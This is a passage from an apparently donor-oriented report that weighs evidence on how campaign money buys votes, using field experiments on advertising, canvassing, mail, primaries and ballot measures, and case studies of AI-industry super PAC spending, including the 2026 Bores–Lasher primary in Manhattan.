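| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
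| Television, Texas governor, 2006 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the four immediate effects are statistically significant. The later estimates have standard errors of 1.4 to 3.4 points, so a lasting effect of a point or two could have gone undetected in any one study. The evidence for fading is convincing because the same pattern appeared with mail, television and canvassing.

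The Texas experiment is the most informative for a donor because it tested real television advertising on a large scale. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues persuaded Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign to let them randomise about $2 million of television and radio advertising in January 2006. They randomly assigned each of 18 media markets a starting week for the television advertisements and an amount of airtime. Pollsters telephoned voters every day. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points.

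J-PAL calculates that the heaviest advertising cost about $3 million a week and moved some 700,000 voters, or less than $5 per voter. But hardly any of those voters would still have been persuaded on an election day two weeks later, so polls taken during the weeks of advertising would greatly overstate its value to a donor.

Not every study finds such a rapid decline. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election*, by Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn, reports on a very large field experiment from the 2014 race for governor of Texas. It found some lasting effects on attitudes towards the candidate who paid for the campaign, and smaller effects on turnout. Kalla and Broockman's seven estimates of the immediate effects of separate parts of that campaign, such as its mail and cable advertising, range from −2.4 to 3.0 points, and chance could explain any one of them.

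If persuasion usually fades within weeks, a general-election campaign should save most of its advertising money for the end, when people are voting. An early gift can still be useful if the campaign saves it for then or spends it on things that last, such as staff or research on voters. A jump in the polls after a summer advertising campaign is not good evidence that the money won votes.

### Testing advertisements before they run

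Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether some campaign advertisements worked much better than others in the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a new sample of Americans either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, and then asked them about the candidates. They tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people in all.

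On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Attack and promotional advertisements had about the same effect, as did advertisements from candidates and outside groups. Effects did not clearly differ among Democrats, Republicans and independents. People in battleground states had already seen far more advertising but reacted much like everyone else, which suggests that one more advertisement keeps most of its effect in a crowded race.

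These experiments had only 1,000 or 2,000 participants a week, so they could rule out very large differences between advertisements but not modest ones. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses far more data. Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, gave the researchers every relevant experiment it had run in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 advertisements and over 500,000 responses, and because it is complete, campaigns could not leave out the failures.

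| Races | Average immediate effect on vote choice | Standard deviation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Below the presidency, 2020 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The differences between advertisements are small in absolute terms, but it is common for one to be 50% better or worse than the typical advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues found that almost none of the features they examined, such as tone, messenger, or use of facts, predicted success consistently from one set of races to the next, though researchers and consultants have many theories about which kind works best. To find out which of its advertisements work best, a campaign therefore has to test them during its own race.

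They estimate that a Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing several versions of an advertisement. Their simulation assumes that each version costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per viewer to test, and that an average advertisement wins one net vote for every $200 of airtime, a figure they take from Sides and colleagues.

Suppose a campaign spends $1 million airing an average advertisement and wins 5,000 net votes, or one for every $200. If it instead spends $120,000 making and testing four advertisements, the best will on average be about one standard deviation, or 50%, better than the typical one. Spending the remaining $880,000 to air it then wins 880,000 ÷ 200 × 1.5 = 6,600 net votes, about a third more. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because a test will sometimes pick the wrong advertisement.

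This calculation assumes that an advertisement that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on television. Survey participants watch the whole advertisement and answer immediately, while people at home see it among many others. The effect may therefore shrink on television, and by different amounts for different advertisements. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue for similar reasons that studies which isolate one part of a campaign overstate its effect in a real election. Testing still looks like one of the better uses of money for a campaign with a large advertising budget. A small campaign gains little from testing because it can't afford to show its best advertisement to many people.

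### Getting supporters to vote

A campaign can also try to get more of its supporters to vote. The evidence on turnout is much better because researchers can check official records to see whether each person in the experiment voted. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects as clearly positive, though smaller in competitive general elections, especially in presidential years. Face-to-face conversations tend to have the largest effect per person reached.

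The North Carolina canvass raised turnout by nearly two points, 43% more than Donald Green and Alan Gerber's review of earlier canvassing experiments would predict. That implies a gain of about 1.4 points for a typical canvass, or one additional voter for every 70 or so conversations. The cost per additional voter depends mainly on the cost of a conversation. The table shows three invented prices for a conversation and assumes that 80% of the additional voters support the candidate, so that each is worth 0.6 net votes, as in Spenkuch and Toniatti's calculation.

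| Cost of a conversation | Cost per additional voter | Cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $360 | $600 |
| $10 | $710 | $1,190 |
| $20 | $1,430 | $2,380 |

Even at $5 a conversation, canvassing costs more per net vote than the $140 to $280 that the television studies imply for Congress. This comparison understates canvassing a little, because the 1.4-point estimate is for a presidential battleground, where most people who can be persuaded to vote would vote anyway. In a quieter election, a canvass should bring out more people for the same money. Better lists also lower the costs per net vote, which would fall to those in the middle column if every additional voter supported the candidate.

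Phone calls and mail usually have smaller effects per person, but they are cheaper. If a conversation costs $10 and raises turnout by 1.4 points, a $1 letter only has to raise it by 0.14 points to be as cost-effective. An experiment would need very many voters to detect an effect that small.

Kalla and Broockman believe that their partner's canvassers won more net votes by getting supporters to the polls than they would have by persuading people. If a conversation near the election shifts the vote by 0.58 points, 100 conversations win about 1.2 net votes, counting two for each voter persuaded. That is slightly more than the 0.8 from a typical turnout canvass in which 80% of the people reached are supporters. But canvassing's effect on turnout is well established, while its effect on vote choice may be zero, so turnout is the better choice for a donor who wants a dependable return.

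Digital advertisements are cheap enough per view that a campaign can show them to the same person hundreds of times. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump by Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit. For eight months before the 2020 election, Acronym showed social media advertisements to about 1.7 million voters in five battleground states and withheld them from a control group of nearly 300,000. People in the first group received an average of 754 advertisements each.

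Acronym's experiment was partly a response to a common complaint that field experiments test treatments too small to have much effect. Acronym gave voters a much larger treatment, but the overall effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17.

Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a statistical model rated as leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two effects is barely statistically significant. In early voting the difference was larger, at one percentage point, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not plan that comparison in advance and treat it as exploratory.

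Acronym spent about $5.20 per person, or $4.6 million on the roughly 890,000 people in those two groups. The changes in turnout amount to about 1,800 more Biden leaners and 1,300 fewer Trump leaners at the polls. If all of these people had been certain to vote for the candidate they leaned towards, the cost would be roughly $1,500 per net vote. Many were not certain to, so the true cost is probably several times higher.

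The experiment did not measure whom people voted for, so the advertisements may have won more votes by persuasion. At $5.20 per person, they would have had to win over about one person in 100 to reach a cost of $250 per net vote. That would be a large effect for a presidential race in which nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump.

### Why television seems to work when experiments find so little

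Most of the apparent conflict between the field experiments and the border studies of television disappears when one compares their effect sizes.

Only two of the 29 late-campaign estimates in Kalla and Broockman's average concern television. Those estimates are −0.39 and 1.22 points, each with an interval more than three points wide. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that evidence on television and digital advertising is scarce.

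The studies also differ in how much campaigning they test. Most field experiments measure the effect of one additional letter, call or visit on people who still receive all other campaign messages. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that about 21 more advertisements per adult changed vote share by a quarter of a point, or 0.012 points per advertisement. That is about a sixtieth of the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues found immediately after a single viewing. Viewers' inattention and the rapid fading of effects could explain much of the difference.

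Precision matters most. To detect a quarter-point effect reliably with no other information about participants, researchers would need to learn how roughly 600,000 people in each group had voted. They can reduce that number by asking participants about their opinions beforehand, but few persuasion experiments come anywhere near it. The television result is well within the combined interval of −0.29 to 0.55 points.

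An effect that small can still be worth paying for, if it is real. If a campaign mails 300,000 voters at an assumed $1 each and persuades one in 800 to switch from its rival, it gains 375 voters, or 750 net votes, at $400 per net vote. That is higher than the television estimates for Congress, but of the same order of magnitude. At Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic figure of one in 175, the cost falls to about $90 per net vote.

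Those 750 net votes would change very few elections. For the candidate imagined earlier, who has a 2% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, they would raise the chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points. A $3,500 share of the mailing would raise it by less than 0.02 points, or about one in 5,700. At a rate of one in 175, the same $3,500 would raise the chance over four times as much. The experiments are not precise enough to show which figure is closer to the truth.

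## Evidence from primaries, ballot measures and early fundraising

Kalla and Broockman predicted that campaign contact would work better in elections without party labels. Experiments with mail, calls and canvassing in primaries and ballot measures suggest they were right, as do the larger effects of television advertising in minor state races and presidential primaries. But the experiments are few, and their results vary too much to give a good estimate of how much more a donor's money would achieve in such elections.

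### Seven estimates from primaries

In the 2017 manuscript of *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman pool seven estimates from five studies of primaries. Miller and Robyn (1975) and Gerber, in *Does campaign spending work?* (2004), each tested mail in a primary for the House of Representatives. Cardy (2005) tested mail and phone calls in a primary for governor of Pennsylvania. Shaw, Green and colleagues (2012) tested recorded calls in a primary for the Texas Supreme Court, and Arceneaux (2007) tested three kinds of personal contact in a local primary.

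| Study and type of contact | Effect in points of vote share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues, recorded calls | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 |
| Gerber, mail | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Cardy, mail and phone | 2.3 | −5.2 to 9.8 |
| Miller and Robyn, mail | 8.8 | −6.5 to 24.1 |
| Arceneaux, canvassers | 18.3 | −7.2 to 43.8 |
| Arceneaux, phone | 18.6 | 2.9 to 34.3 |
| Arceneaux, visits by the candidate | 42.3 | 5.1 to 79.5 |

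The manuscript gives an average effect of 4.51 points in primaries, with an interval from −1.40 to 10.42. Because that interval includes zero, the average is not significant in the usual sense. The manuscript still describes "clear significant effects" in primaries, and Kalla and Broockman kept that wording in the published article. The article also describes an 11-point effect as nearly three times the primary average, which implies an average of about four points.

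The average depends heavily on how one calculates it. The simplest method assumes that contact has the same true effect in every primary and weights each estimate by its precision. This gives an average of 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.8, and puts 99% of the weight on Gerber's mail and the recorded calls. Kalla and Broockman instead allowed the true effect to vary between elections, which gives small studies more weight, so three very uncertain estimates from one local race pull the average up. Another common formula for estimating that variation gives an average of 1.6 points. Without Arceneaux's race, the precision-weighted average of the other four estimates is 1.1 points, and those four differ no more than expected by chance.

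There is fairly good evidence that contacting voters has some effect in primaries, but a campaign that expects a 4.5-point effect is relying on the race Arceneaux studied. About one point is a more sensible guess for mail and calls.

### The experiments behind the averages

Gerber's experiment in a congressional primary is the most precise of the seven. According to J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?*, it covered 38,155 households. The incumbent sent mail to households where someone had voted in an earlier primary, but only in wards that Gerber chose at random. In the official results, the incumbent's margin was 2.7 percentage points larger in those wards than in the others. In an experiment covering 93,189 households during a congressional general election, an incumbent's mail had no effect.

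That general-election mailing also supplies most of the precision in Kalla and Broockman's average for general elections. Their contrast between primaries and general elections therefore depends mainly on two mailings by incumbents who were expected to win easily. The gap between the two results is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect of an incumbent's mail in a quiet primary is an imperfect guide to what mail could achieve for an unknown candidate in a close one.

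Gerber also worked with a challenger in a general election for mayor in Connecticut. The challenger's margin grew by one vote for every 12 households that received mail, a large effect but one imprecise enough that chance could explain it. Gerber concluded that the incumbents' campaigns had failed and the challenger's had worked. If that is right, voters' unfamiliarity with the candidate may matter as much as the lack of a party label to guide them.

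Arceneaux's estimates are much larger partly because they cover only the people the campaign reached. The adjustment for people the campaign missed also magnifies any chance error. The true effect of a visit from the candidate could be anywhere from 5 to 80 points.

Visits by candidates may still be unusually persuasive. Barton, Castillo and Petrie (2014) tested them in a general election and also found a large effect, of 20.7 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 41.1. Donors can't buy more of the candidate's time, although an early gift might free up time the candidate would have spent fundraising.

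Some campaign contact in small primaries, such as yard signs, seems to achieve nothing. Green, Krasno and colleagues (2016) tested signs in a mayoral primary and a county commission primary. In each race, the candidate did an estimated 1.4 points worse where the signs stood, with standard errors of 5.7 and 3.1 points respectively.

Kalla and Broockman added their own primary experiment, in which Working America canvassed for Jim Kenney, a candidate for mayor of Philadelphia, six weeks before the 2015 Democratic primary. A week later, support for Kenney was about 11 points higher among people who had heard the pitch. In the last week of the campaign the estimated effect was still 9 points, whereas in general elections the effects of early persuasion had mostly vanished by then. But only 155 people answered the second survey, and the confidence interval runs from about −5 to 23 points. The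 other primary experiments all took place close to election day, so this is the only hint that persuasion might last longer in a primary.

Working America's leaflets in North Carolina in 2016 offer a more direct test of party labels. At the end of a visit, canvassers gave voters leaflets about the governor's race, in which the ballot showed each candidate's party, and about a state Supreme Court race, in which it did not. In the randomised experiment, the leaflets raised support by 3.7 points in the governor's race and by 9 points in the court race (interval about 1 to 17). The same canvassers gave both leaflets to the same people, so differences between electorates can't explain the gap, but chance or a better leaflet for the court race could.

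### Ballot measures

Kalla and Broockman's evidence on ballot measures is stronger. They pool 23 estimates from five studies and find an average effect of 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. However, 12 of the 23 estimates come from one mailing in Oregon and five from one campaign in Colorado. For the test of how much the estimates vary, the manuscript repeats the result for primaries, apparently by mistake, so it does not show whether the ballot-measure studies agree.

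The Oregon mailing is the most informative experiment in either group. *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2015) studied Defend Oregon, a political action committee that took a position on all 12 statewide measures in November 2008. Defend Oregon planned to send guides to most households in the state. Rogers and Middleton randomly chose 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive none. Together, these precincts had 320,921 registered voters.

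Defend Oregon sent different versions of the guide to households it expected to be progressive, moderate or conservative. The conservative version discussed the measures in terms of taxes and government waste. Households on the list received an average of 1.2 guides each.

On 10 of the 12 measures, the margin shifted by 2.5 to 6 points in the recommended direction. The other two appeared in only one version of the guide, which went to about a fifth of the households, and hardly anyone campaigned on them. The guides had no meaningful effect on turnout and did not noticeably increase the number of people who completed the lower part of the ballot, so they must have worked mainly by changing how people voted.

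Defend Oregon's guides probably changed two of the results. Oregon voters rejected new mandatory prison sentences by about 2 points, and they rejected a limit on political fundraising through public payrolls and other public resources by 1 point. Defend Oregon opposed both measures, and its guides moved the margin on each by 5 to 6 points. This assumes that the guides also worked in large precincts, which the experiment left out, but without the guides both measures would have passed even if the effect there had been considerably smaller.

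Seven donors supplied 80% of Defend Oregon's budget that year, giving between $600,000 and $5.3 million each. This is unusually direct evidence that a few rich donors can change policy through an election.

Earlier studies comparing spending with results disagreed about whether money could help pass a ballot measure. Elisabeth Gerber concluded in 1999 that business groups and others with few grassroots members could not get measures passed by spending money. Other researchers found that money could defeat a measure but not pass one. Stratmann (2006) compared advertising across California's television markets and found that it could either raise or lower support for a measure. The Oregon experiment supports Stratmann, since the guides also increased support for two contested measures that Defend Oregon favoured. Selection could explain the earlier findings that money did not help pass measures,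 as it could explain the findings on incumbents' spending.

The Colorado campaign urged voters to reject five measures in 2008, making up to four visits and two phone calls to each voter. Kalla and Broockman use data from Keane and Nickerson (2013) to estimate effects of 3.0 to 6.3 points among the people reached. But the vote counts they used would mean that only 9% of voters in the control precincts rejected an affirmative action measure that split the state almost evenly. Those counts may be margins between "no" and "yes" votes. If so, the true effects would be about half as large.

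Ternovski, Green and Kalla (2012) found that Working America's 2011 canvassing in Ohio on a collective bargaining law changed the vote by 6.5 points among the people contacted (interval 2.4 to 10.6). The remaining estimates, from two smaller canvassing studies, are too uncertain to add much.

### Cost per net vote without party labels

The working paper on the Oregon mailing, Rogers and Middleton (2012), includes a cost calculation. It assumes that each guide cost $0.75, or $0.90 per household on the list. That list covered 85% of households with a registered voter, and the average effect was 3.5 points of margin on each of 12 measures:

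Cost per net vote = ($0.90 × 0.85) ÷ (0.035 × 12) ≈ $1.84

This divides the cost among votes on all 12 measures. For a donor who cares about only one of them, the cost rises twelvefold to about $22 per net vote, or $33 in 2026 dollars. The formula assumes each household casts one ballot, so the true cost may be lower. Even at $33, the guides cost about an eighth to a quarter of the $140 to $280 per net vote that the television studies imply for congressional general elections.

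A leaflet about a single measure might not do as well. Rogers and Middleton suspect that voters welcomed a compact, factual guide to a long ballot. Oregon also votes by mail, so people could fill in their ballots with the guide beside them. In the same election, according to Rogers and Middleton, an abortion-rights group that corrected voters' beliefs about Oregon's Republican senator paid $40 per net vote, or $60 in 2026 dollars. A well-chosen message in a partisan race may be nearly as cheap per vote as the guide.

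If 1,000 households receive mail in a candidate primary and each casts one vote, Gerber's 2.7-point effect on the margin is worth 27 net votes. At an assumed $1 per letter, one letter to each household would cost roughly $37 per net vote, and a series of four would cost $148. If only half the households vote, both figures double. Mail in a primary thus looks somewhat cheaper than television in a general election, though perhaps not by much.

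The size of the electorate may matter more. If 50,000 people vote in a House primary and 300,000 in the general election, a thousand votes is 2 percentage points of the primary vote but only a third of a point in the general election. If both races look equally close in equally reliable polls, a net vote is six times as likely to decide the primary. If a net vote also costs the same in both races, the same donation would be six times as likely to change the winner in the primary.

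### Selection in congressional primaries

No experiment has randomised a large share of a primary campaign's budget, so evidence about total spending comes from comparing campaigns. Researchers then have to separate the effect of money from donors' tendency to back stronger candidates, which is harder in primaries than in general elections. In general elections, they can adjust for how the district usually votes, which predicts most of the result. Primaries have no such baseline, and donors know things about the candidates that aren't in any dataset.

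In Maine's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, Graham Platner attracted many small donations by becoming nationally known, as Teixeira (2026) describes in *How the Far Left Tapped Into a Money Machine*. Whatever drew donors to him could also have drawn voters, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the money.

Candidates can also raise money after they win. In Pennsylvania's 2024 Democratic primary for treasurer, Erin McClelland lent her campaign $100,000 and raised only $13,000, yet beat a well-funded, party-endorsed candidate. She then raised over $11,000 in three weeks (Meyer 2024, *She beat the party-backed candidate for Pa. treasurer*). A study that compared total fundraising for the year with primary results would count that money as if it had helped her win.

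Candidates backed by an established party network usually win their primaries. In the House primaries covered by the case studies in *Appendix to Bawn et al. 2022* (Bawn 2023), 23 of 25 such candidates won. One of the two losers faced another candidate with similar support. The other, Rudy Hobbs of Michigan, lost to Brenda Lawrence, who was backed by the national fundraising group EMILY's List.

Those 23 victories overstate the networks' power if the networks preferred candidates who were already likely to win. But comparing the candidates' votes could also understate it. Bawn describes how an endorsement backed by serious money showed that a candidate could run a strong campaign, which tended to keep other candidates out of the race. If the main effect of outside money is to discourage potential rivals from running, a regression of votes on spending will miss it, because those rivals do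 not appear in the election results.

### Whether early money causes success

Early fundraising could work in the same way. A new candidate has no voting record and often no reliable polls, so a group deciding whom to endorse may look at the first fundraising report. A high total suggests that the candidate can afford a full campaign and that people who know the candidate think the effort is worthwhile. The resulting endorsements bring volunteers and more donations, and a potential rival may decide to wait for another year. An early dollar would then do more than pay for advertising, which is why Eric Neyman's model for AI safety donors multiplies the value of early gifts.

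Adam Bonica's 2017 study of candidates' professional networks found that early fundraising predicts winning, and that lawyers benefit because their colleagues are a ready source of early donations. *No Experience Required* (Porter and Steelman, 2023) examined newcomers to politics. In 2018, nearly half of the experienced candidates who ran for seats with no incumbent running lost to someone who had never held office. Porter attributes part of newcomers' success to the early money they can now raise nationally, according to the Niskanen Center's *How primary elections enable polarized amateurs* (2022).

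That pattern could arise even if early money had no effect. Suppose half of all newcomers are strong candidates, who win 60% of the time, and half are weak ones, who win 10% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of the strong candidates but only 20% of the weak ones raise a lot of money early. The candidates with a lot of early money would win 50% of their races (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), and the others would win 20%. An analyst who could not observe strength would see a gap of 30 points, even though more money would not improve a weak candidate's chances.

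A later paper, *Evaluating inexperience in congressional elections* (Porter, 2024), supports one such explanation. It found that Republican candidates gain from being political outsiders and Democratic candidates from being female or non-white. Most of the female and non-white Democrats who run and win have never held elected office. If voters prefer these candidates anyway, early donors may be the first people to show that preference.

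Early money is a weaker signal of a candidate's strength when outside donors also fund weak candidates. With the same numbers, an endorsing group that sees a high early fundraising total can infer an 80% chance that the candidate is strong, because strong candidates are four times as likely as weak ones to raise that much. If wealthy donors from outside the district funded every weak candidate up to the same level, only 44% of well-funded candidates would be strong, and the group would have good reason to pay less attention to the total. Federal reports name larger donors and the states they live in, so party leaders and rivals can often tell when a total comes from one national network.

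Such money would still pay for staff and advertising and might worry a rival, but it would be a weaker sign of the candidate's appeal than the same amount from many local donors. A better test would require that some candidates receive early money for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Until someone finds such a case, an early gift is plausibly worth more than a late one, but any specific multiplier is a guess.

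### Crowded and expensive primaries

Primary voters have no party label to guide them, but after several well-funded campaigns and outside groups have advertised for weeks, they have heard of the main contenders and know the usual attacks on them.

Kalla and Broockman argue that competition alone doesn't stop campaigns from persuading voters, since nearly all of the primaries and ballot measures in their data were competitive. But Gerber's precise estimate comes from a primary that the incumbent won easily, and the candidate in Miller and Robyn's experiment won by about two to one. Only Cardy's study took place in a very expensive primary, the 2002 race for governor of Pennsylvania, where the two sides spent nearly $30 million. Its interval, from −5.2 to 9.8 points, is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

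The guides worked in Oregon in 2008 even though voters there also faced heavy campaigning. State-level candidates and measure campaigns spent $54 million, and the Senate race was the most expensive in the country per person. But most of the advertising was about other contests, so people could reach November with no opinion on a building-permit measure. In a Senate or House primary with heavy outside spending, by contrast, the advertising is about the choice the donor wants to influence.

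A crowded field also makes each persuaded voter less valuable. In a field of five, most of the people who switch may come from candidates who were going to lose, and each of those voters adds one net vote against the strongest rival instead of two. If 30% come from the strongest rival, each persuaded voter adds 1.3 net votes on average, so the cost per net vote is about 50% higher than in a two-candidate race with equally persuadable voters.

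## What AI-related election spending from 2022 to 2026 shows

Donors worried about catastrophic risks first spent heavily on a congressional race in 2022, in a primary with nine candidates and no incumbent. By 2026 two rival networks of AI super PACs were spending tens of millions of dollars. Nobody assigned this money to races at random, so estimating its effect on each race requires judging what would have happened without it.

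### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Carrick Flynn had worked on AI governance but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics when he ran in the 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's 6th district. He had never held office and had only recently moved back to the state. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent over $10 million on the race. Flynn came second to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who had about $1 million in super PAC support and won roughly twice as many votes.

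We don't know how Flynn would have done without the money, so we can't credit it with his second place. Hardly anyone in the district had heard of him, so the advertising may have won him most of his votes. His donors still gained nothing, because only the winner takes the seat.

The money may also have lost Flynn votes. Rivals and a local news outlet portrayed him as a tool of the crypto industry, and a local Democratic official said afterwards that voters who had seen his advertisements constantly still did not know what he had done. Bankman-Fried also gave $1 million to $2 million each to several candidates with more political experience. Their opponents made the same accusation with less success, though this may be because those candidates were stronger to begin with.

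Flynn's supporters mostly concluded that a candidate needs a local record before a large budget can help. Flynn's fundraising had shown warning signs. The same official found fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with over 750 to Salinas.

Some supporters also misread PredictIt's odds, which gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each, as a sign that the race would be close. A candidate can have even odds when the final margin is likely to be wide. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 points ahead to 20 points behind, the candidate has a 50% chance of winning but only a 5% chance of finishing within one point of the rival. If the range is four points either way, the chance of winning is still 50%, but the chance of finishing within one point is 25%, so a small gift is five times as likely to matter.

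### Fairshake's model

Most PACs give small sums to many politicians. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* says they usually get attention in return, since a legislator who notices a donation of a few thousand dollars takes that group's call first. In 2024, Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by crypto companies, instead raised a very large fund, spent some of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and used much of the rest to attack critics. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that the AI super PACs copied this model.

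Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. She finished third, about 16 points short of a place in the general election, so she almost certainly would have lost without the attacks.

The Ohio Senate race is harder to judge. Fairshake spent about $40 million against the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown, and took credit when he lost. At the $140 to $280 per net vote that the television studies imply, $40 million would buy roughly 140,000 to 290,000 net votes. Brown lost by about 206,000, so Fairshake's claim is possible. But outside groups pay more for airtime than candidates do, and Brown's allies may have raised more money in response to the attacks. Ohio also voted for Donald Trump by 11 points that year. Crediting Fairshake would require knowing how Brown would have done in that electorate without either Fairshake's money or the response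 to it.

Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than in 2024. The advertising may still have reduced his vote, since 2026 was a much better year for Democrats. The two results mostly show that a national swing can easily hide the effect of even a very large sum.

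### Alex Bores in New York

Jerry Nadler's retirement opened a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan, New York's 12th district. The candidates included Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules for AI, promised to keep him out of Congress. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, a network with close ties to the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter rules and spent money to help Bores.

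Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Reports of Public First's spending in support of him range from roughly $12 million (Politico, *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*) to about $15 million (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. Other groups also supported Bores, including a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. In all, super PACs spent $18 million to $19 million on his side.

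*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of Micah Lasher, another state legislator, although news coverage presented the race as a contest between AI companies. Including his contribution, about $18 million in outside money went against Bores or for Lasher, almost the same as the amount on the other side. The campaigns' own budgets were much smaller. By 3 June, Bores had raised $3.7 million and Lasher $2.6 million. George Conway, a lawyer known for his criticism of Trump, had raised the most of any candidate, $6.6 million, and won 6% of the vote.

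| Poll (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Hart, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Honan, 16–22 April | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Hart, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | not given |
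| Emerson, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Election, 23 June | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% | |

Democratic pollsters conducted all of these polls except Emerson's. The vote shares come from City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), which reported that Lasher led by about four percentage points with nearly all votes counted. A supporter of Bores put the gap at a few thousand votes, which would mean roughly 100,000 people voted.

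#### Did the attacks sink Bores?

Without the attacks, Bores might have won the four extra points he needed. Studies of presidential primaries suggest that advertising can have effects of that size. But he would also have had less help, because much of the money that supported him came in response to the attacks. Public First exists to counter Leading the Future, and other donors stepped in because the industry had singled him out. Blaming the attacks for his loss would require evidence that they took more votes from him than the extra advertising, volunteers and attention won him.

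The polls cannot settle this because most of the money came after them. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous spending tracker, put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at about $7 million on 29 May. By that count, two-thirds of the eventual $21.3 million came in the last three and a half weeks. Lasher led by two points in the mid-May Emerson poll and won by about four. That change is well within the poll's margin of error and very small for so much advertising, which suggests that the two sides' spending largely cancelled out.

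#### Did the attacks help him?

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, argues that the attacks backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). The attacks did bring Bores national attention and money, but candidates who start out unknown usually gain support once voters begin to pay attention. Between the Emerson poll and the election, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher, whom no AI group attacked, gained 17.

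Bores's supporters also had a reason to look for good news in his defeat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." A survey would be better evidence of a backlash than the rise in his support if it asked voters whether they had heard who paid for the attacks and compared their opinions of Bores before and after.

#### Did endorsements decide it?

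Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom Lasher had worked, also supported him, and two other candidates left the race and endorsed him. Lasher had a base on the West Side, which Nadler had represented for decades, while Bores represented part of the East Side. These are familiar advantages in a primary, and Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win.

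The timing of the polls only weakly supports this reading. Two and a half weeks after Nadler's endorsement, Lasher was still level with Bores in one poll and had only 11% in another. An endorsement may take months to reach voters, since the campaign has to advertise it. Party leaders also like to endorse likely winners. Still, the endorsements and Bloomberg's money are enough to explain a four-point win without any effect from AI advertising.

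#### What was at stake

If the attacks on Bores did work, they replaced one supporter of the RAISE Act with another. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and promised to regulate AI in Congress. He also supports a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores does not. Dean Ball, who was then about to take a senior policy job at OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

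Donors who supported Bores were likewise paying only for the difference between him and Lasher. Bores knows AI unusually well and might have worked harder on it than Lasher will.

### Direct gifts to candidates

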